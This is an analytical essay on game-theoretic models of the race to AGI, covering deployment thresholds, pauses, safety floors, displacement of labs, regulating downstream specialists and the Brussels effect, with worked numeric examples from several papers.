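He suggests making the first country to deploy bear a private liability for misalignment, secured by money it posts in advance. Only the leader would pay it, so it wouldn't cancel out. In the example, a liability of 14 would raise the deployment threshold from 5.8 to 14, just enough to make the country indifferent between deploying and waiting.

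But a country can usually impose such a liability only on its own labs. If only one of the two countries does so, the other's threshold stays at 5.8 and it deploys anyway. With a liability slightly above 14, the careful country's payoff falls from −2 to −4.8 and the chance of catastrophe remains 20 per cent, which is the kind of outcome the opponents warn about.

### What waiting can buy

Tan's cancellation depends on comparing the two payoffs at the same moment and with the same chance of alignment. If one country waits, the other deploys immediately, and its AGI is just as likely to be misaligned. In the general formulas, q1 is zero and r1 equals r0.

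His own comparison with nuclear deterrence shows that the disaster cancels out in the AGI race because the rival is certain to go ahead, not just because both sides would suffer. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits keeps the peace, which is worth about zero. The threshold for a first strike is then (I + (1 − π)c)/π, where π is now the chance that the strike succeeds. With the numbers above, doubling c from 40 to 80 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 22.5. A nuclear war would also be a disaster for both sides, but there a larger disaster does more to deter a first strike.

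Suppose waiting gives a country time for safety research. Tan assumes that the chance of alignment, π, grows with the time spent on it, so that π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the years of research and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.4, four years of research give a chance of about 0.80, and a fifth year raises it to about 0.87.

A country that could deploy now expects −2 if it does. If it waits a year and its rival still hasn't deployed, it can deploy a safer AGI worth 0.866 × 10 − 0.134 × 40 − 2, or about 1.3. If the rival deploys before then with a 0.80 chance of alignment, the country expects −4.8. Waiting is therefore better unless the rival has more than a 54 per cent chance of deploying during the year. A larger catastrophe favours restraint. If c is 80 instead of 40, waiting is better unless that chance exceeds 68 per cent.

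A country could even gain by waiting if it was certain to lose the race as a result, as long as the delay made the rival's AGI safer. The improvement would have to satisfy:

(r1 − r0)(B + c) > π(A − B) − I

With c at 40, the rival's chance of alignment would have to rise by 2.8/44, or about 6.4 percentage points. With c at 80, about 3.3 points would be enough. The rival might take more care if it no longer felt rushed. But in a tie, it can deploy today and doesn't trust the other country to keep waiting, so it has little reason to take more care.

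Tan's conclusion therefore applies to a very close race, in which the rival would use any pause to deploy. He accepts that a leader who knew its rival couldn't deploy for a long time could ignore the pressure to go first and use the break-even threshold. His result also requires both AGIs to be equally safe. If each country believes its own would be safer, the risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out when it compares deploying first with letting its rival do so, and gives it a reason to hurry.

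Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a race in which safety keeps improving while the firms wait. Two firms each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm is beyond that threshold.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single hazard rate. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

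- Below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent restraint isn't an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

The last result implies that a shared catastrophe can motivate restraint by one side alone. Above the upper limit, a leader gains from a short pause even if its rival never stops racing. During the pause nobody is beyond the safety threshold, so nobody is at risk, and the leader values that safety more than the part of its lead it gives up.

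With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one example the hazard is 0.9, just below the upper limit. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up then earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races throughout, so slowing down alone costs it about 1.5 per cent. If safety advances at 0.9 of the firms' top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint profitable at much lower hazard levels.

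In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no end. Firms earn profits continuously, and one that falls behind can recover. For a country that fears permanent defeat, the danger would have to be much greater to justify a pause. The model is meant for profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

### When the winner's caution counts

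Roussel and colleagues model a race to superintelligence in which two states each choose to race or to pause. The winner's system is certain to be safe if that state paused, but has a 15 per cent chance of being unsafe if it raced. The 15 per cent figure draws on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 per cent or more.

A state's expected payoff is:

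(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

Here s is the chance that the state's own system is safe, and s′ is the chance that its rival's system is safe. A safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, so a safe loss is worth 1 − W. C is the harm from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. In the common notation, A is 1, B is 1 − W and c is C.

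In this model, a state that pauses keeps developing AGI, but more slowly and carefully, and it can still win. Pausing is therefore more like strict rules than a ban. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both states do the same. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's odds of winning, P/(1 − P), are multiplied by e^b, where b = (1 − 0.85)/σ and σ is technological uncertainty. When σ is high, extra speed helps less, because nobody knows what it takes to succeed.

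With σ = 0.1, b is 1.5 and the multiplier is about 4.5. Two equal rivals start with odds of 1 to 1. If one pauses, its odds become 1 to 4.5, so it still wins about 18 per cent of the time.

Comparing the payoffs from pausing and racing gives a threshold for C in each case. If the rival pauses, pausing is better if:

C > W(1 − e^(−b))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

If the rival races, it is better if:

C > sW(e^b − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

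Both formulas use s = 0.85. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1), the second formula gives 0.85 × 3.48 × 0.5/0.15 − 1, or about 8.9. The table also shows a leader and a laggard.

| Chance of winning if both do the same | Chance of winning if it pauses alone | Pausing pays if the rival pauses and | Pausing pays if the rival races and |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (leader) | 67% | C has any value | C exceeds 1.0 |
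| 50% (equal rivals) | 18% | C exceeds 1.6 | C exceeds 8.9 |
| 10% (laggard) | 2% | C exceeds 3.7 | C exceeds 16.8 |

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" by which outcomes are stable. Three are possible when the rivals are equal. In Preemption, where C is below 1.6, both rivals race. In Trust, where C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a coordination game. In Safe Harmony, where C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

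The remaining world, Subversion, can occur only when one country leads and the other lags. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning and C is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If C is above 3.7, the laggard also does better by pausing, so both pause without either having promised to.

On the scale of the earlier examples, with A at 10 and B at 4, W is 0.6. Equal rivals should pause alone only if c is above about 49, so at c = 40 they are in the Trust world. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning should pause alone if c is above about 1.8, and the laggard should pause too if c is above about 18. At c = 40 the laggard gets 4.6 by pausing and 3.5 by racing, because it would probably lose the race anyway and would expose itself to a catastrophe that the leader was avoiding. At c = 10, which is below its threshold,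 the laggard would race.

The general payoff formula from the original argument gives the same thresholds. If the two states' systems are equally safe under lax rules, strict rules at home don't change the rival's safety and h is zero, then restraint alone pays if:

q1(a1 − a0)(A + c) > (q0 − q1)a0(A − B)

The left side is the home effect, and the right side is the loss from being less likely to win. For equal rivals in Roussel and colleagues' model, q0 is 0.5, q1 is 0.18, a0 is 0.85 and a1 is 1. With A = 1 and B = 0, the two sides are equal when c is about 8.9.

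This shows why restraint can't lower the risk in the other two models. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the careful country wins with probability x, but its caution doesn't make its AGI any safer, so a1 − a0 is zero. In Tan's model, q1 is zero because a country that waits always loses. In both cases the left side is zero, however large c is.

| Model, with a racing rival | Chance that the careful country wins (q1) | Does caution make its own AGI safer? | Risk of catastrophe if it holds back alone |
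|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | 0.3 | No | Unchanged |
| Tan | 0 | Not in time to matter | Unchanged |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals | 0.18 | Yes | Falls from 15% to 12.3% |
| Roussel and colleagues, leader | 0.67 | Yes | Falls from 15% to 5% |

For misalignment, Roussel and colleagues' treatment of safety is the most plausible of the three, because the danger comes from a particular system and depends on how its developers built it. But they assume that a pause makes the system perfectly safe, which favors restraint. If a pause raised the chance of alignment only to 0.95, the threshold would rise from 8.9 to 13.8 for equal rivals and from 1.0 to about 2.0 for the leader.

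The result is also very sensitive to how much a pause slows a state down. If σ is 0.05 instead of 0.1, a state that pauses against an equal rival wins only 5 per cent of the time, and C has to exceed 53. If the state would have had a real chance by racing, this threshold grows without limit as its chance of winning after a pause approaches zero. This happens if strict rules drive every lab out of a country that was in the race, because the home effect disappears.

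For a country that never had a real chance, however, with σ at 0.1, the threshold approaches about 18.7 and goes no higher. Its rules do very little for safety, but it also has very little to lose in the race.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more realistic because governments see a growing danger. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also point to the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and to the AI safety institutes that followed. Two members of the group are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll and campaigns for a prohibition.

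This evidence shows more concern, but it doesn't show that any government puts C above its threshold. More concern would also help in only some races. Tan is right that it changes nothing in a tie where the rival is about to deploy, but it can change a great deal if one country has a comfortable lead.

### The leader's room and the laggard's temptation

A leader can hold back only so long before it loses its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI takes over AI research, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the leader takes 18 months to get through this period at full speed, and the follower is six months behind.

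If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and puts the computing power into safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27 per cent. The follower's cooperation adds very little to a pause of that length because the leader still finishes first and knows much more about safety by then.

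A six-month lead allows a 12-month pause because the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and must rely on its own slower research, so it takes 12 months to overtake the leader. A leader that only slows down can stay ahead for longer if it moves at least as fast as the follower could on its own.

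Gan's numbers illustrate a scenario and aren't estimates. Several of them come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example puts the risk of racing at 75 per cent. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for instance by using its AI defensively. Without that assumption, even a two-year pause by both countries leaves a risk of 79 per cent instead of 7, because the second country goes on to finish its own system.

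The leader can also pause for much less time if its rival doesn't need to copy. A follower that kept up entirely through its own research would close the same six-month gap in six months, and one with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. How much Chinese labs depend on distillation therefore matters a great deal for American policy. If they depend on it very little, the United States could pause for only about half as long as Gan's main example suggests. If they depend on it heavily, better security would give the United States more time. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas spread lets the leader pause for about 15 months and lowers the risk to 18 per cent.

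The laggard has much weaker reasons to hold back than the leader. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with a 10 per cent chance of winning gives up most of that chance by pausing alone, and lowers the risk only from 15 to 14.6 per cent. If it expects the leader to race, it faces nearly the same danger whatever it does, so it may as well try to catch up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests how people behave in a race of this kind. Participants often chose unsafe development in every version of the game, even when the maximum private risk was 0.9, and falling behind made them more likely to do so. A private risk, which falls on the player who takes it, should deter more than a shared one because it doesn't cancel out. The experiment can't show how a government would behave with far more at stake and more time to think, but it gives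 little support to the hope that a country that has fallen behind will be careful because the danger is great.

In the same model, a jurisdiction like the EU, with perhaps a 1 per cent chance of building the first superintelligence, would lower the risk only from 15 per cent to 14.97 per cent by pausing alone.

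## When strict rules raise the risk

A country with leading labs can change the global risk far more than a jurisdiction like the EU can, and sometimes for the worse.

### When the race passes to less careful labs

The usual worry is displacement, where strict rules at home hand the race to foreign labs that take less care. In the general formulas, this makes the rules counterproductive when:

(q0 − q1)(a0 − r0) > q1(a1 − a0) + (1 − q1)(r1 − r0)

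The left side is the safety lost through displacement, and the right side is the safety gained at home and abroad.

In the base example, home labs have a 0.85 chance of alignment and foreign labs 0.80. Full exit therefore lowers the chance of a safe outcome by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 and the country's payoff by 2.19. Only 0.60 of that loss comes from the greater risk of catastrophe (0.015 × 40). The other 1.59 comes from the country's smaller share of the gains from an aligned AGI, which is not a loss to the world if somebody else gets those gains.

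If the rules change nothing abroad, the condition simplifies to:

q1/q0 < (a0 − r0)/(a1 − r0)

In the example, the right side is 0.05/0.15, so the rules raise the risk if home labs keep less than a third of their chance of winning. If foreign labs had only a 0.60 chance of alignment, the right side would be 0.25/0.35, and home labs would have to keep at least 71 per cent of their chance for the rules not to raise the risk. Displacement is therefore most dangerous when foreign labs are much more careless and the rules add little to safety at home.

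The fall of 0.015 assumes that foreign labs replace the home labs. If the home labs instead move abroad and keep their methods and their chance of winning, an AGI from abroad has a 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.815 chance of being aligned. That equals the chance of a safe outcome under lax rules, so the strict rules don't change the risk. A government concerned about displacement should therefore worry more about careful labs falling behind than about them moving abroad.

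Home labs also differ in how careful they are. Suppose the country has two labs, each with a 15 per cent chance of coming first, and their chances of alignment are 0.95 and 0.75. The average is still 0.85. If the rules push out only the careless lab, its chance of coming first passes to foreign labs, whose chance of alignment is 0.05 higher, so the chance of a safe outcome rises by 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075. If the rules push out only the careful lab, the chance of a safe outcome falls by 0.0225. A duty to test for dangerous abilities adds the least work for labs that already do it, so it should mostly slow the careless ones. A licence that delays every lab by six months slows careful and careless labs equally.

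### Every developer thinks it is the safer one

The displacement argument needs home labs to be safer than foreign ones, and this is just what people in a race like to believe about themselves. David Tan examines the effects of that belief in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his basic model, the loss from a catastrophe cancels out when a country decides whether to deploy first, because both AGIs are equally safe. It no longer cancels if a country thinks its own AGI has a better chance of alignment (π) than its rival's (π′). If the winner takes everything, the gain from deploying first is:

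πA − I + c(π − π′)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is what the country thinks it gains by saving everyone from a more dangerous AGI. The country deploys first if:

A > (I − c(π − π′))/π

Suppose deployment costs 2 and the rival's AGI has a 0.80 chance of being aligned. A country that thinks its own AGI is no safer deploys if A, the benefit of an aligned AGI, is above 2.5. If it puts its own chance of alignment at 0.82, the threshold falls to about 1.5 when c, the harm from a catastrophe, is 40, and to about 0.5 when c is 80. At 0.85, with c at 40, the threshold is zero, so the country would deploy before its rival however small the benefit. A country that thinks its AGI is safer than its rival's therefore has more reason to race the more it fears a catastrophe.

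Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of the labs. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman has described US-led AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. They may all be sincere, but at most one of their companies can be the safest.

Acting on the belief can also reduce the lab's safety advantage. If the speed of learning in Tan's formula for safety research is again 0.4, four years of work give a 0.80 chance of alignment and three and a half years give 0.75. A lab that was really five percentage points safer than its rival would lose most of that lead by deploying six months earlier.

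Home labs may still be safer, since some labs surely take more care than others, but a government can't rely on the labs' own claims about this. If current safety techniques work badly everywhere, a0 and r0 may both be low and close together. Displacement would then set the country far back in the race but change the global risk very little. Outside testing would at least give the government some evidence about a0 before it decided how much to fear displacement.

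### How a rival responds to a safety floor

Rules can raise the risk even if every home lab keeps its place. If q1 equals q0, they are counterproductive when rivals cut safety so much that:

(1 − q0)(r0 − r1) > q0(a1 − a0)

In the base example, safer home labs add 0.03 to the chance of a safe outcome. The chance of alignment abroad would have to fall by more than 0.03/0.7, or 4.3 percentage points, to outweigh this gain. For a jurisdiction with a 1 per cent chance of hosting the first AGI, a fall of about 0.1 points would be enough.

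A rival might take less care if it sees a chance to overtake. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competing teams choose their level of safety. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a weaker team can easily win by skimping on safety when μ is small.

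A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − E, where E is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. Translated into the common notation:

E = (A − B)/(A + c)

With A at 10, B at 4 and c at 40, enmity is 0.12. If a foreign winner would dominate everyone, so that B is −20, enmity rises to 0.6. A larger c lowers enmity, so in this model fear of a catastrophe makes teams more careful. Fear has no such effect in Tan's basic model, where neither country's choices can make its AGI safer.

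The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowing more about the teams' capabilities generally raises the risk. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay in front, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands has to choose a safety level that suits its average position. But if skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for everyone to know all the capabilities than for each team to know only its own. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill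 matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks.

This matters for laws that require labs to publish test results. Publishing a lab's safety methods may help its rivals build safer systems, but publishing what its unreleased model can do also lets them see how far ahead it is. A government could avoid some of the danger by having labs report capabilities confidentially. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

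### A floor under one team

Armstrong and colleagues don't include a regulator. The results below extend their model by imposing a minimum safety level, or floor, on one team.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by d. To win, the follower must be less safe than the leader by slightly more than d. If the leader's safety is d/E or lower, winning isn't worth the risk to the follower. The leader therefore sets its safety at d/E, with a maximum of 1.

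Suppose d is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, which corresponds to a B of −15 in the earlier examples. Without a floor, the leader sets its safety at 0.4 and wins. The table shows what happens when its government requires more safety than that.

| Floor for the leader | Who wins | Winner's safety | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or up to 0.4 | Leader | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | Follower | 0.3 | 0.15 |
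| 0.6 | Follower | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | Follower | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 1 | Follower | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The leader loses the race with a floor of either 0.5 or 0.8, but the 0.5 floor raises the risk while the 0.8 floor lowers it. In general, floors between d/E and d(1 + 1/E) raise the risk. Above that range, the leader is so careful that the follower can win without taking much risk. With a floor of 1, the leader is certain to lose but is as well off as it was without any rule.

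In this example, the leader wins with a safety of 0.4 when it faces no floor, while the follower sets its own safety at 0.2. With a floor of 0.5 for the leader, the follower raises its safety to 0.3 and wins. The risk goes up because the new winner is less safe than the old one, though the follower's added safety offsets part of the increase.

If a third team is only 0.05 behind the follower, those two compete with each other once the floor has put the leader out of the race. The follower can then keep its lead with a safety of at most 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, however strict the leader's floor is, so every floor above 0.4 is counterproductive. A strict rule for a single leader is therefore much riskier when several unregulated labs are close together behind it.

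A safety floor for the follower has the opposite effect. If the follower can't go below 0.5, the leader can raise its own safety to 0.7 and still win. The follower would have lost anyway, and its payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.35 because the winner is safer. So strict rules in a country that is behind can let a foreign leader be more careful and still win, provided that the leader notices the rules and wants to be more careful.

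If neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, a minimum safety level for one also makes the other safer. With μ and enmity both at 1, each team would choose a safety of 0.5. If one has to choose 0.7, the other raises its own to about 0.62, because it is now more likely to win and so has more to lose from a disaster. The risk of disaster falls from 50 to 34 per cent, and the regulated team's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

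All of these results assume that rivals know about the floor and respond to it carefully. The follower in the table cuts exactly as much safety as it needs to. A real lab wouldn't know the exact amount and might cut more to be sure of winning, which would widen the range in which a floor does harm.

### When rules help a whole industry

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well, rather than work out their best choice as the teams in the previous model do. The developers meet in pairs and race over many rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions and advances at a speed of 1. An unsafe one skips them and advances at a higher speed, v, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy their opponent's last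 move.

In a short race, the final prize matters much more than the income from each round, but in a very long race the income matters more. If the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with an income of 4 per round from ordinary products. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round.

In a short race, the costs of safety and the income from each round are small enough to ignore. Two safe developers each get half the prize on average, and two unsafe ones get half of (1 − p)v times the prize per round, because they reach it sooner but may lose it. Both do better by being safe if (1 − p)v is below 1, which means:

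p > 1 − 1/v

But a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the race. Safe behaviour spreads through the population only if it does better on average against an even mixture of safe and unsafe opponents. That requires a higher risk:

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the limits are about 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers learn to be safe without rules. Between the limits, they would all gain from safety but learn to be unsafe, so regulation helps them. Below 0.33, they do better on average by taking risks, so forcing them to be safe leaves them worse off. With more than two developers in each race, the range above the upper limit disappears and the range where regulation helps expands.

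In a long race, safe behaviour usually spreads on its own. If the risk of a setback is low, Han and colleagues even recommend less monitoring, because too many developers act safely, which lowers everyone's earnings.

Han and colleagues call regulation harmful when it reduces developers' average earnings. By that standard, rules that make everyone safer but poorer are harmful, even though they lower the risk of a catastrophe. The standard also leaves out everyone who isn't in the race. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and face a 30 per cent chance of a setback, they earn 5 per cent more on average, which counts in the model as a reason not to regulate. If the setback were a global catastrophe, no sensible government would accept that risk for a 5 per cent gain. Han and colleagues find that spreading the damage among the racers doesn't change the limits in a short race,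 but people outside the race would bear most of the damage from a misaligned AGI.

The model shows why a rule that binds only one developer may fail when a rule that binds all of them would succeed. In the middle zone, a developer that is the only one to act safely loses the whole prize to an unsafe rival. The same thing can happen within a country if the regulator doesn't catch labs that break the rules. Honest labs then slow down, dishonest ones overtake them, and the rules shift development to careless labs.

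*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends this model by letting developers see how much a regulator has invested in detecting unsafe work before they decide how safe to be. Better detection can be enough to make them all switch to safe behaviour. By the same calculation as before, in a short race with v at 1.5 and p at 0.6, where a developer drops out if caught, the regulator would need to catch about 24 per cent of unsafe developers for safe behaviour to spread.

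Bova and colleagues consider a market of private regulators and warn governments against paying them only for catching offenders. Regulators who deter everyone would then earn nothing, so they would stop investing and developers would go back to being unsafe. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they have missed unsafe behaviour that they should have found. Alalawi and colleagues find that rewards for catching offenders can sustain enforcement, but regulators may stop earning those rewards once there are no offenders left to catch.

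### How people behaved in a race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the theory on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a race against one other company. In every round, each company chose safe development, which moved it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. A race had at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

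The winner received a prize worth £2 but, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version.

From the second round on, people chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time, whether the maximum was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, the experimenters had predicted that people would act more safely with the 90 per cent maximum. In a 10 per cent version, which the experimenters added later, people chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time. A separate test of people's willingness to gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

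The experiment's design may partly explain why raising the maximum risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race against a rival who was always safe, a player could win by choosing unsafe development just once. Even in the 90 per cent version, doing so carried only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. A lab tempted to skip a test may likewise see skipping it as a small risk that could decide the race.

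The other findings come from analyses the experimenters hadn't planned. In the main ones, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. A model that allows for differences between pairs gives a smaller effect, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. In a fuller analysis, being behind made unsafe choices more likely when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. That effect is statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). It reverses when the player had chosen unsafe development in the previous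 round.

The finding that people tended to copy their rival is probably more useful for states. If governments do the same, visible restraint in one country could encourage restraint in another and raise r1. The country that had slowed itself down would be the first to feel pressure from falling behind. Its labs might look for shortcuts that the rules didn't forbid, and its government might repeal the rules.

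But the experiment didn't impose a rule on one player, so it can't show how a rival would respond to one. The players also decided alone, within two minutes and for small sums. A government has advisers and intelligence about its rival, but its voters and generals may hate coming second much more than a paid volunteer does.

### Rules on the wrong companies

Strict rules can make AI less safe even in a country with no foreign rivals and no labs that want to leave. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study the effects of a law that covers only companies that adapt a general model for a particular use, such as a medical chatbot.

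In this economic model, a developer first builds a general AI model and decides how much safety work to do. A specialist then adapts it and can do more safety work. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two share. Each pays for its own safety work, and each extra bit costs more than the last.

Without regulation, the developer does some of the safety work because it gets part of the revenue. If a law requires the finished product to meet a minimum safety standard and makes the specialist responsible for meeting it, the developer can do less because the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist may then stop at the minimum, which can be lower than the level of safety the two would have reached without the law.

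The table gives an example with chosen numbers. The two companies split the revenue equally, each gets 1 for every unit of final safety, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. (In the paper, they bargain over the split.)

| Rules | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Final product must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
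| Final product must reach 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and final product 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without rules, the developer and the specialist each add 0.5 to the product's safety, for a total of 1. If the law requires 0.8 from the specialist, the developer adds nothing and earns slightly more than before. The specialist stops at 0.8, so the product is less safe than it was without the law.

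In this example, a standard between 0.75 and 1 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. Below 0.75, nothing changes, because the developer would lose too much revenue by leaving the work to the specialist. Above 1, the product becomes safer, but the developer can push nearly all the cost onto the specialist. A standard of 1.2 leaves the specialist with no profit.

Requiring 0.6 from the developer as well gives the same final safety of 1.2 and leaves both companies better off than without any rules. Without rules, each company does too little safety work because the other receives half of the benefit, and the law commits both to doing more. Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern in an example with three specialists. A standard for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe, while standards for both the developer and the specialists avoid this.

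The effect is possible whenever the developer would have done some safety work without the law and the specialist was making a profit. In the general formulas, it makes a1 lower than a0, so the home effect becomes negative. Jurisdictions with few labs are the most likely to make this mistake, because they can most easily regulate the companies that adapt and use AI. A foreign lab could then do less for safety and leave its local customers to satisfy the law, which would lower r1.

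The parallel with AGI is incomplete because Laufer and colleagues assume that safer products earn more and that a specialist can add whatever safety the developer left out. A hospital or software company can stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice, but it probably can't align an AGI that its developer failed to align, and it can't stop a model from escaping control before the developer shares it. A law that relied on such companies could fail to prevent these failures even if every company met its standards. A government that wants to reduce the risk from misalignment therefore has to reach the labs themselves, including those that develop their models abroad.

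## When one jurisdiction's rules reach beyond its borders

A country's rules can change how foreign labs work. Foreign labs may follow the rules to keep their customers in that country, and other governments may copy them. A government can also promise restraint if its rivals do the same, or try to coerce its rivals. Let r1 be the chance that an AGI built abroad is aligned when the country has strict rules, and r0 the chance when its rules are lax. If any of these responses or policies makes foreign labs more careful, r1 is higher than r0.

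In the base example with partial exit, raising r1 from 0.80 to 0.83 turns the country's loss of 0.96 into a gain of about 0.23. The country breaks even when r1 rises by about 2.4 percentage points.

The rules don't have to reach every foreign lab to do this. Suppose the labs that sell in the country account for half of the foreign labs' combined chance of coming first, and the rules raise those labs' chance of alignment by six points. The average chance of alignment abroad then rises by three points.

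### One version for the whole world

After the EU made USB-C chargers compulsory, Apple switched to USB-C worldwide, starting with the iPhone 15. Lancieri and colleagues give this as an example of the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread because companies would rather sell one product everywhere than make a separate one for Europe. The term comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, apply her idea to AI. They list five conditions that make companies more likely to follow a jurisdiction's rules elsewhere:

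- The market is large, and a few multinational companies serve most of it.
- Its rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects.
- Its regulators can write workable rules and punish companies that break them.
- Customers at home and abroad keep buying even if the rules make the product dearer or less capable.
- Keeping two versions costs more than selling the compliant version everywhere.

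A company has to decide whether to stay in the market and, if so, whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. It stays if:

earnings in the market > cost of compliance + the smaller of (cost of a separate version, loss from selling the compliant version elsewhere)

If it stays, it sells one version worldwide when:

cost of a separate version > loss from selling the compliant version elsewhere

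Suppose a foreign lab earns 10 in the regulating country and 30 elsewhere. A compliant version costs it 2. Selling that version elsewhere would cut its earnings there by 5 per cent, or 1.5. Keeping a separate version for other countries costs 0.5 if the two differ only in a filter, but 4 if the lab has to train a second model.

| The lab's choice | Profit if the versions differ in a filter | Profit if they need separate training |
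|---|---|---|
| Withdraw from the country | 30 | 30 |
| Sell two versions | 37.5 | 34 |
| Sell the compliant version everywhere | 36.5 | 36.5 |

The lab sells two versions if the rules require a filter and one if they require different training. If it earned only 3 in the country, it would still add the filter there, but it would withdraw rather than train the model differently. A country with a small market therefore can't easily export the rules that would change a model most.

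Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for splitting a product into regional versions near the start of development. Rules on training data may require this, but other rules allow a late split. Tesla, for example, cut back Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A lab can likewise show only Europeans a notice that they are talking to a chatbot.

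High training costs favour training a single model for all markets. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020, while Scott Alexander guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25–75 billion. No lab would pay that twice to offer Americans a less carefully made model. But labs can make many changes after training, when a second version is much cheaper.

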